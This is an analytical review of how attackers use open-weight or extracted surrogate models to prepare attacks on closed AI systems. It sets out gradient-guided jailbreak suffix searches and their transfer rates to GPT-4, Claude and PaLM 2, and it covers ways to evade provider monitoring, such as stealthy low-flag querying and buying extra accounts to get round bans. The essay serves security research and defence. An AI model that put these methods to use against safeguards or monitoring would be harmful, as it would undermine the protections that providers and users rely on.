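# Open-weight models as stand-ins for attacking closed models, and what resistance to model extraction protects

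## Surrogate models, transferred attacks and model extraction

In machine learning security, a surrogate is a model on which an attacker prepares an attack meant for a different model. The attacker develops the attack on the surrogate, whose internals they can inspect, then uses it against the target, the deployed model or service they want to mislead or misuse. If the attack also works on the target, it has transferred. Attackers once commonly obtained a surrogate through model extraction, which means copying the target by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. Now that anyone can download capable models, it is no longer obvious what extraction adds.

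### Closed and open-weight models

A language model or an image classifier is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests and receive answers). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. People often call such models "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

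Their framework, developed jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is based on the difference in control between closed and open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model can decide who gets access, monitor how they use it and withdraw a version that goes wrong. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards of a released model are relatively easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by less than a year.

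### What an attacker does with the inside of a model

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model err. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the altered one as a yield sign.

The adversarial inputs that matter most for chatbots are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Success is harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on road sign recognition, where a wrong label is easy to identify, because someone has to judge whether the chatbot's reply really helped with the forbidden task or only sounded willing. Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but this figure means little unless the reader knows which person or program judged the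 replies.

White-box access means access to a model's parameters and internal activity, as opposed to its outputs alone. Its main use to an attacker is that it makes the gradient available. During training, a developer calculates how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's error, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker can run almost the same calculation on the input and adjust the input to raise the error. The simplest version, which Papernot and colleagues took over from earlier work, is

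$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, c(F, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $F$ the model and $c$ a measure of how wrong the model is. The gradient $\nabla_x c$ gives the direction to change each pixel to make the model more wrong, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far each pixel moves. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so attacks on language models use the gradient to guide a search among possible words.

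Without the parameters there is no gradient to calculate. An outsider has to estimate it, borrow it from another model or do without.

### Three routes to a closed model

In a surrogate attack, the attacker prepares the input on a model to which they have white-box access, then sends it to the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found that success depends on how similar the two models are, at least near the boundaries where their answers change, and on how well the attack generalises beyond the model it was built on. The main advantage is that the attacker does not need to query the target before the attack. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who must get past a victim's detection system and cannot query it beforehand.

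An attacker can use a ready-made surrogate, which is a public model used as it is, without first training it on the target's answers, or a target-specific surrogate, which the attacker has trained or adjusted to imitate one particular target. Model extraction is a way to make a target-specific surrogate.

Another route is to query the target repeatedly, changing the input in response to each answer. If the service returns confidence scores, attackers can use small changes in the scores in place of the gradient, which they can't compute without the model's weights. If it returns only a label, they can still follow the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, report that recent methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks on chatbots often automate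 this process, with one language model writing candidate prompts and another judging the target's answers. Querying the target exposes the attacker, since the provider receives every failed attempt.

The remaining route is to write prompts by hand, which requires no gradients, only some idea of how developers train language models. Vassilev and colleagues sort these prompts into two families. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover.

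Real attackers combine these methods. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, some of which prepare an input on a surrogate and then refine it by querying the target. Others use the target's answers to tune a surrogate the attacker already has. A public model tuned this way is partly a copy of the target, so the difference between ready-made and target-specific surrogates is one of degree.

### Two ways to be a good copy

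Extraction means reproducing a model's behaviour or abilities from its answers to queries. With language models, this is usually done through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models, and outsiders have recently distilled other companies' models on a large scale.

An attacker cannot recover a model's exact weights by querying it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In a common kind of network, one can double the weights going into an artificial neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's behaviour, so no number of queries can reveal which of the equivalent versions the provider is running. An attacker can only hope to copy the model's behaviour, and the paper distinguishes two standards for judging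 such a copy.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. Write $C(x)$ for the copy's answer to an input $x$, $T(x)$ for the target's and $y$ for the truth:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[C(x) = y] \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[C(x) = T(x)]$$

Suppose the target is a spam filter that mislabels four of ten messages. Copy A labels all ten correctly, so its accuracy is 100 percent, but its fidelity is only 60 percent because it disagrees with the target on the four mistakes. Copy B repeats the target's labels, mistakes included, so its accuracy is 60 percent and its fidelity is 100 percent. Someone who wants a free spam filter would do better with A, but a spammer who wants to get past the target would do better with B, because it reproduces the mistakes the spammer is looking for.

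Jagielski and colleagues call the two motives for extracting a model theft and reconnaissance. Theft saves the attacker the cost of building a model or, as *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) puts it, provides a substitute for a commercial service. Reconnaissance gives the attacker a model with white-box access on which to prepare another attack.

The spam filter example exaggerates the difference between accuracy and fidelity because the filter is wrong so often. If a target is right 97 percent of the time, a copy that is always right agrees with it 97 percent of the time. With a good target and everyday inputs, the two scores therefore tend to rise together. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) ran several extraction methods against two image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. The best copy of the easier classifier,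 which sorts images into ten categories, reached 79.9 percent accuracy and 81.4 percent fidelity. The best copy of the harder one, which has a hundred categories, reached 60.4 percent accuracy and 64.9 percent fidelity. On inputs like these, an attacker stealing the model for its accuracy and one preparing attacks on the original would have picked the same copy.

A copy trained on a model's answers matches the model less closely on the kinds of inputs an attacker uses than on ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a small classifier of clothing images, under conditions very generous to the attacker, who had the target's own training set. The copy agreed with the target on 93.4 percent of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1 percent of adversarial images made against the target and 60.2 percent of random noise images. Even when the copy also started from the same random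 settings as the target and saw the data in the same order, agreement on adversarial images was only 73.6 percent.

This is less of a problem for the attacker than it sounds. Fidelity requires both models to give the same answer, but an attacker who only wants the target to be wrong doesn't need it to make the same mistake as the copy. How faithful a copy must be for attacks to transfer is an empirical question, and early experiments found that surprisingly low fidelity was enough.

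### How extraction became a first step

Before 2016, published attacks on neural networks required the attacker to know the model's internals or collect a large labelled training set like the developer's. Papernot and colleagues wanted to remove both requirements, so their attacker sees only the labels that a remote classifier returns.

The researchers attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. They had uploaded the training images themselves, but MetaMind chose the model's design and kept its parameters private. The classifier was 94.97 percent accurate. Acting as outsiders, the researchers started with a small set of digits, in one run 100 that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and had the target label them. They trained a substitute model on those labels, made new images by altering the existing ones in directions that changed the substitute's answers, and sent the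 new images to the target for labeling. After six rounds, the trackpad set had grown to 6,400 images.

The substitutes were mediocre at reading digits. The one that started from trackpad drawings was 67.0 percent accurate, and the one that started from 150 standard test images was 81.2 percent accurate. Yet the target misread 78.7 percent of the adversarial images made with the first and 84.2 percent of those made with the second. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60.1 percent accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.4 percent. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly connected to the success of its attacks. A copy too inaccurate to be worth stealing could therefore still be useful for preparing attacks on the target.

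In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained simple substitutes with 800 queries each and got Amazon's classifier to misread 96.2 percent of the altered inputs and Google's to misread 88.9 percent.

All these numbers warrant some caution because the researchers owned the classifiers they attacked, and because the digit experiments allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is noticeable, though the digit stays readable.

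The companion paper also tested whether attacks transfer between models that are not copies of each other, which matters more here than its headline figures. The researchers split a set of digit images into five separate parts, trained a model on each, and tried attacks made on one model against the others. More than 94 percent of attacks transferred between logistic regression models, a simple statistical type, and at least 49 percent between deep neural networks. Transfer between different types of model was less consistent. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8 and 38.3 percent depending on which model the attack was made on.

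An attack could therefore transfer from a separate model trained for the same task, without the attacker copying the target. But in 2016 attackers often lacked such a model, or the labelled data to train one. A company's fraud detector or malware filter was a narrow tool trained on data that outsiders did not have, and there was often no suitable public equivalent. Extraction let attackers use the target's outputs to label their own data.

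The idea has since become standard. Vassilev and colleagues write in their taxonomy that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, so preventing it can reduce attacks that depend on knowing a model's architecture and weights. This is the security argument for extraction resistance, meaning measures that make a model harder to copy through queries. But in discussing language models, they also describe open-weight models as a workable base for attacks on closed systems. An attacker who can start from an open-weight model may have nothing to gain from copying the closed one.

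### The layers around a modern target

The classifiers of 2016 returned a label for any input, whereas commercial chatbots now have several safeguards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* calls combining such safeguards defence-in-depth, the idea being that one layer should catch what another misses.

Refusal training, the innermost layer, trains the model to decline harmful requests, so this safeguard is in the weights. External classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists such filters among the controls that developers now combine. In account monitoring, the provider looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests over time, traces them to their source and can cut off access. Tse and colleagues note that a developer loses this last ability entirely once its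 weights are public.

The layers help, but in late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The layers also make it harder for one model to serve as a surrogate for the whole system, because a model that resembles the chatbot may not resemble the filter in front of it, let alone the people and programs that monitor the account.

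The marginal value of a copy is therefore the amount by which it raises the attacker's chance of success over the best alternative, whether that is a downloaded model, direct queries or a handwritten prompt. Now that capable open-weight models are freely available, in which cases does a copy of the specific target still give an attacker an advantage? Where it does not, do measures against extraction protect the safeguards against misuse, the commercial value of the model, or something else?

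## The argument that open-weight models make extraction unnecessary

An attacker who can download a capable model for nothing seems to have little reason to build one out of thousands of monitored queries. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker does better with a surrogate that they can inspect and experiment on than without one.
2. Attacks prepared on the open-weight models already available reach the target often enough to be worth trying.
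3. A copy of the target would be little better for preparing attacks than those models.
4. Nobody can recall weights after their release.

If these claims are true, an attacker who can't copy a provider's model can still use a free substitute that works almost as well, and no later policy can take it away. Extraction resistance then adds little to the safeguards against misuse.

It is tempting to conclude further that extraction resistance mainly protects the developer's revenue. That doesn't follow without another premise:

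5. Extraction causes no safety harm except by helping people attack the original model.

RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short description of the threat, takes the usual view that attackers can use a stolen model to practice attacks on the original. Most of the other consequences it lists are commercial, such as lost revenue and competitive advantage. But RAND doesn't compare the stolen model with one the attacker could have downloaded, and the argument that open-weight models make extraction unnecessary depends on that comparison.

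### How each premise could fail

Experimenters could refute the premise that surrogates help by showing that attackers with full access to a close copy of the target get past its safeguards only as often as attackers with no surrogate. The first conclusion would still stand, because if no surrogate helps, not even a copy of the target, then a provider that prevents copying keeps nothing useful from the attacker. This reasoning holds only if "help" includes rehearsal as well as gradients, since an attacker with no use for gradients might still benefit from trying thousands of prompts on a copy while no provider is watching.

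The claim that attacks prepared on open-weight models work on the target would fail if such attacks rarely transferred to the closed systems people use. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives a small example of poor transfer. A text attack prepared on a close relative of the target succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, while attacks prepared on models from two unrelated families never succeeded. Benchmark scores can't settle how often attacks transfer, because two models can have similar scores and still fail on different inputs, and the attacker needs inputs that make both fail. The scores are better suited to estimating how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026, and in October its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities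 at six to seven months.

To test whether a copy does better than a public model, researchers need to compare the two directly, with the same target, attack method and effort. If the copy did much better, that would refute the third premise. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found such a gap on a small image classifier, using an approximate copy recovered from simulated measurements of power consumption, not from queries.

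Older studies of extraction are hard to use for this purpose. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and collected the settings of 12 that measured whether attacks made on the copy transferred to the original. The size of the alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, which could by itself explain large differences in success. Many papers also don't report whether the attacker started the copy from a public pretrained model. If the attacker did, that model may account for some of the success that the paper attributes to extraction.

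The premise that released weights cannot be recalled is the safest of the five. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes releases as irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation because prevention alone no longer suffices once weights are public. Recalling a model would require finding and deleting every copy. Today's open-weight models will therefore remain available, but they may not remain good surrogates. If developers stopped releasing new ones, the old ones might grow less similar to the newest closed models, and attacks that transfer now might stop transferring.

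Any harm from copying that doesn't involve an attack on the original would refute the last premise. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that thieves who stole a model's weights could train away its safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. A copy made through queries could be dangerous in the same way to the extent that it acquires the target's abilities. Banerjee also suspects that a stolen frontier model would sell for little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, though he makes an exception for unreleased models.

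Even if extraction did no other harm, how much commercial value resistance protects would still be an open question. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2024) found that extraction often saves attackers less than researchers assume, because current methods work well mainly for attackers who already have data like the target's.

### The marginal value of a copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a way of judging open-weight releases by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same reasoning applies to copies. Let $S$ be an attacker's chance of succeeding before the provider stops them. The marginal value of extraction is

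$$V = S(\text{copy}) - \max\{S(\text{open model}),\ S(\text{no surrogate})\}$$

The formula subtracts the attacker's best alternative, and $S(\text{no surrogate})$ covers handwritten prompts and direct queries.

If surrogates don't help, $S(\text{copy})$ is no greater than $S(\text{no surrogate})$, so $V$ is zero or negative. If a copy is little better than an open-weight model, $V$ is small whether or not attacks developed on open-weight models usually succeed. When those attacks usually fail, attacks developed on the copy usually fail too, and the safeguards are holding against both.

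If open-weight attacks often succeed, that also limits how much a copy can add. No chance can exceed 1, so $V$ can't exceed 1 minus the chance of success with the attacker's best alternative. If an attacker with a downloaded model already succeeds nine times in ten, a perfect copy can add at most 0.1, and we know this without building the copy. If the downloaded model works one time in ten, a copy could add up to 0.9, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does better.

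$S(\text{copy})$ also has to include the risk of getting caught while making the copy. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* that every label the attacker collects requires a query, which may raise both the bill and the chance of detection. Downloading an open-weight model carries no such risk. Extraction resistance can lower the attacker's chance of success against the target by at most $V$, and by less if it doesn't prevent all copying.

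### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Suppose that each live attempt on the target succeeds with chance $p$, that the provider catches each attempt with chance $f$, and that all these events are independent. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. They reach attempt number $n$ only if the previous $n-1$ attempts all failed without the provider noticing, so the chance that success comes no later than the first detection is

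$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p\,[(1-p)(1-f)]^{n-1} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-f)}$$

A success that the provider detects on the same attempt counts as a success, since the attacker already has the answer.

With $f$ at 5 percent, an attacker whose attempts each work 2 percent of the time has about a 0.29 chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt works 10 percent of the time, the chance is about 0.69. So if the better alternative gives 2 percent per attempt and a copy gives 10, the copy adds 0.40 to the attacker's overall chance, far more than the 0.08 it adds to a single attempt. If the alternative already gives 10 percent and the copy gives 12, the copy adds only 0.04 to the overall chance.

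The value of the copy also depends on how vigilant the provider is:

| Chance of detection per attempt | $S$ at $p$ = 2% | $S$ at $p$ = 10% | Value of the better surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A better surrogate, such as an extracted copy, helps most when the attacker can expect several tries but not hundreds. An attacker can make up for a poor surrogate by trying many times if nobody is monitoring. If the provider catches every attempt, the attacker gets only one try, so the copy improves only that one.

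These values of $p$ are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a success rate of about 50 percent within ten attempts, which would mean about 7 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent.

But real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter blocks one prompt because of its subject, it will probably block the next ten on the same subject. In the extreme case, "10 percent" means that the attack always works on one harmful request in ten and never on the other nine. A second attempt is then useless, and the chance of success is 0.10 instead of 0.69. The copy that improves 2 percent to 10 adds 0.08 to the chance of success instead of 0.40. But it keeps this advantage even without monitoring, because repeated attempts with the weaker surrogate will never succeed on the requests where it fails.

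Failure and detection are also linked. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that screen for bad content, where a failed attempt is precisely one that the system flags. A flagged query can cost the attacker their account, while an unflagged one costs almost nothing. They propose counting the two separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

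In tests of existing attacks that query an image classifier repeatedly, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries. The attack that needed the fewest queries used a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. If a provider had only a 5 percent chance of acting on each flagged query, the chance that it would act on none of the 244 would be about four in a million.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed stealthier versions of the attacks that drew between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that a few hundred flagged queries are still enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can use millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also a burden on the attacker. A surrogate is valuable against a system that flags queries because most of the failures happen on the attacker's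 own computer, where the defender can't flag them. The choice of surrogate matters less if the attacker can expect to succeed within the first few live attempts.

Cheap new accounts help the attacker with the poor surrogate most. Debenedetti and colleagues note that people can get round a ban by buying more accounts. If the provider can't link them, an attacker with $k$ accounts succeeds with chance $1-(1-S)^k$. With three accounts, the chance rises from 0.29 to 0.64 for the poor surrogate and from 0.69 to 0.97 for the copy. With ten, the chances are 0.97 and nearly 1, so the copy adds only about 0.03, and it is more natural to measure its value in money. The attacker needs 3.45 accounts on average with the poor surrogate and 1.45 with the copy, so making the copy is worthwhile only if it costs less than two accounts. A provider can prevent this by linking accounts through payment details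 or similar prompts. New accounts also don't help an attacker whose attempts all fail for the same reason.

### Defending against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, for attacks from public models. The attacker has white-box access to every public model for the same task and can submit adversarial inputs to the target, but can't train or fine-tune a model or refine an input through a long series of queries.

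Sitawarin and colleagues chose these assumptions by considering which attacks other defences fail to stop. A company can keep its weights secret, which rules out direct white-box attacks. It can also return labels without confidence scores, limit query rates and look for suspicious patterns, all of which hinder attackers who need many queries. These measures don't stop an attacker who prepares an image on a downloaded model and submits it once. Such an attack also takes few resources and little expertise, and the researchers expected it to become the most common kind in security-sensitive applications.

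Their defence uses the same public models. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during its training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. This protects somewhat even against white-box attackers, but it makes the model noticeably worse on normal images. PubDef instead prepares the attacks on public models beforehand and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}),y)\Big]$$

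The first term is the model's error on a normal image $x$ with label $y$. The second is its error on versions of the image altered by attacks on public models, where $\pi_i$ is the weight given to the $i$-th combination of public model and attack method. Training with attacks on just three or four public models was enough, as long as those models had been trained in different ways.

For the test, Sitawarin and colleagues paired each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks, and reported accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

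| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
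| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The zeros are good evidence that public models suffice for attacking undefended image classifiers. An attacker who picks the right public model and method already succeeds every time, so extracting a copy of the target would not improve the attack. This generously assumes that the attacker picks correctly, though Sitawarin and colleagues cite a method for choosing a good public model with few queries.

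The rows for PubDef complicate the argument, because PubDef blocks most attacks from public models and so leaves room for a copy to do better. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined and well-funded attacker could have the target label a set of images, train a private surrogate on them and perhaps bypass the defence. They excluded this attacker by assumption and did not test the attack. But they found that white-box attacks reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero, so a sufficiently close copy would defeat it. The defender can download public models and train against them in advance, but can't do this with an attacker's private copy. A provider that defends better against public surrogates may therefore have more reason to worry about extraction.

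An attacker may also gain a lot from knowing whether the target is defended. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers and found that attackers did better with a defended surrogate if the target was defended, and with an undefended one if it wasn't. Against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended ones, even the weakest defended surrogate reduced accuracy by almost 5 points more than undefended surrogates did. Public models of both kinds are available, so the attacker needs only to learn which kind to download.

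All of these experiments involved image classifiers and pixel changes within a fixed limit. A jailbreak can be any text, and a chatbot does not choose from a short list of labels, so the percentages do not apply directly to language models.

### What studies assume the attacker knows

A fair estimate of $V$ has to give the attacker the same knowledge and resources with the copy as without it. Suya and colleagues found that research on image attacks often doesn't compare attacks on equal terms. They sorted the attacks in their survey by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much information each answer contains, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They treated public pretrained models separately, because an attacker who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without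 seeing it.

In the most thoroughly studied setting, the attacker can't query the target but has a surrogate trained on data from the same source, which makes attacks more likely to transfer. But a company's training data are often proprietary. Suya and colleagues think the most realistic case may be an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, and they found little work on it.

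An attack can look better than it is when it is compared with one that has less information. One study had reported that its attack, which used four public surrogates, needed fewer queries than an established attack that used none. Suya and colleagues reran the comparison and found that the study's attack averaged 1,242 queries and the established attack 2,317. They then gave the established attack the same four surrogates, so that it first tried images prepared on them and started its query search only when those failed, and its average dropped to 117 queries.

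A study of extraction could make the same mistake by comparing a carefully trained copy with a single public model used as is. The attacker without the copy should have the best public models, combined if that helps, as many queries as the other attacker used for extraction, and enough computing time. Suya and colleagues found that one method's success rate rose from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent when they let it run long enough on the surrogate, where no provider can see the work. The attacks succeeded on the surrogate almost at once but took much longer to reach their best results on the target, so an attacker who stopped at the first local success would have stopped too soon.

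Suya and colleagues suggest that extraction could still produce better surrogates if attackers started from a public model and adjusted it with the target's answers, but they did not test the idea. This could take many queries. One extraction method that requires no real images used at least four million on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

They also warn that good public models may not exist outside image recognition, particularly in security-critical fields. Oliynyk and colleagues make the same point about differences between domains. Where no good public model exists, $S(\text{open model})$ drops out of the formula, and the attacker has to choose between making a copy and working without a surrogate.

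## Text jailbreaks made on unrelated open-weight models

People who attack chatbots have plenty of public models to practise on, unlike people who attack fraud detectors or malware filters. But a jailbreak prepared on one company's open-weight model still has to work on a closed model that another company trained separately. Two models are unrelated if neither was built from the other and they don't share a base model.

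### Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave the first strong evidence that an automatic search could find jailbreaks that transfer. They searched for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text to append to a harmful request, that would make the model open its answer by agreeing. The idea is that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. If $r$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ the pieces of an agreeable opening, the search tries to minimise

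$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(a_i \mid r, s, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The search follows the gradient of this loss on the surrogate. To find suffixes that would work more widely, the researchers added up the loss over 25 requests and several models. They made two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and a third on those models plus two similarly sized versions of another chatbot, Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

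| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row gives the attacker four tries at each request, using three separate suffixes and a longer one that joins them together. For PaLM 2, the researchers drew eight answers per try and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Even a single suffix made without access to GPT-4 raised the attack success rate against it from 8.0 to about 30 percent. The suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2.

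Vicuna was related to the GPT models because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggest this is one reason the GPT models were so vulnerable. If they are right, part of the best-known transfer result came from a public model that was a rough copy of one of the targets. This can't be the whole explanation, since the attacks also transferred to PaLM 2, which had no such link to Vicuna.

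Zou and colleagues also noticed that a longer search could make transfer worse. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the 500 search steps and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. The suffix was apparently overfitting to the surrogates. By contrast, Suya and colleagues had found that one image attack transferred far better when it ran longer.

### Models that resisted

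The result led many researchers to believe these suffixes would work on almost any chatbot. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested that belief on 13 open models. The 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

Six of the 13 had gone through preference training, in which developers train a model on judgements of which answers are better. These were two sizes each of Llama 2 and Gemma and two versions of Starling. The developers of the other seven had only fine-tuned them on example answers. For each model, Meade and colleagues measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate for the request alone:

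$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \text{rate with suffix} - \text{rate without suffix})$$

They made three suffixes on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. The average increase was close to zero on all six preference-trained models. Some of the other models were vulnerable, but not consistently. Two newer attack methods did no better on the preference-trained models.

Meade and colleagues used the same 25 requests to make the suffixes and to test them, which favoured the attacker. But their searches ran for about 1,730 steps on average, and Zou and colleagues' finding suggests that this could have hurt transfer. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original 500-step experiment, they got similar results on the models that the two studies shared, and still found no transfer to Llama 2. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little to GPT-4.

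Suffixes didn't transfer much better between models of the same family. Those made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Even suffixes made on the 13-billion version raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average. With this method, a perfect copy of that model would therefore have given an attacker almost no help.

In a side experiment relevant to imitation, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The student refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models. Yet after 100 search steps, suffixes had raised its rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while the original chatbot's rate had not risen. Fine-tuning had reproduced the chatbot's refusals of plain requests but not its resistance to attack,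 so an attacker who practised on the student could easily be misled about the original.

Meade and colleagues don't claim that no suffix transfers to preference-trained models, only that this search doesn't reliably find one.

### A less demanding search

A better search did find some jailbreaks that transfer. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original goal was too strict. It rewards one exact opening, so it penalises a harmful answer from the surrogate that starts with a slightly different heading. Models differ in the wording and formatting they prefer, so forcing one surrogate into an unnatural format doesn't help the attack work on the target. The researchers changed the goal so that it no longer forced the surrogate into a particular opening, and they scored only the opening's first few tokens.

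The attack prompts were made on Llama 3 and, separately, on Llama 2, using 20 requests, then tested on a standard set of 200 requests. Each figure in the table is the average success rate, in percent, over three searches.

| Target | Made on Llama 3, old goal | Made on Llama 3, relaxed goal | Made on Llama 2, old goal | Made on Llama 2, relaxed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 17.8 | 88.2 | 18.7 | 82.3 |
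| Qwen2 | 31.5 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 24.0 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2.2 | 21.0 | (source) | (source) |
| Llama 3 | (source) | (source) | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Average | 18.4 | 50.3 | 20.5 | 49.9 |

Averaged across targets, half of the attacks now transfer, but most of the improvement came from targets with weak defences. On GPT-4 the rate more than doubled but stayed under 17 percent. The newer attacks sometimes worked on Llama 2 and Gemma, which had resisted the older suffixes almost completely, so their apparent immunity was at least partly due to weaknesses in the earlier search for suffixes.

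The relaxed goal also raised success on Llama 3 itself from 31.5 to 85.2 percent. An attacker who judged the prompts by their success on Llama 3 would have greatly overestimated their success on GPT-4. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that high success rates are still difficult to achieve against stronger models.

### Newer closed models

Few published studies measure transfer to recent closed models. Studies from 2026 mostly tested models released in 2025 or earlier, not the strongest closed models of late 2026.

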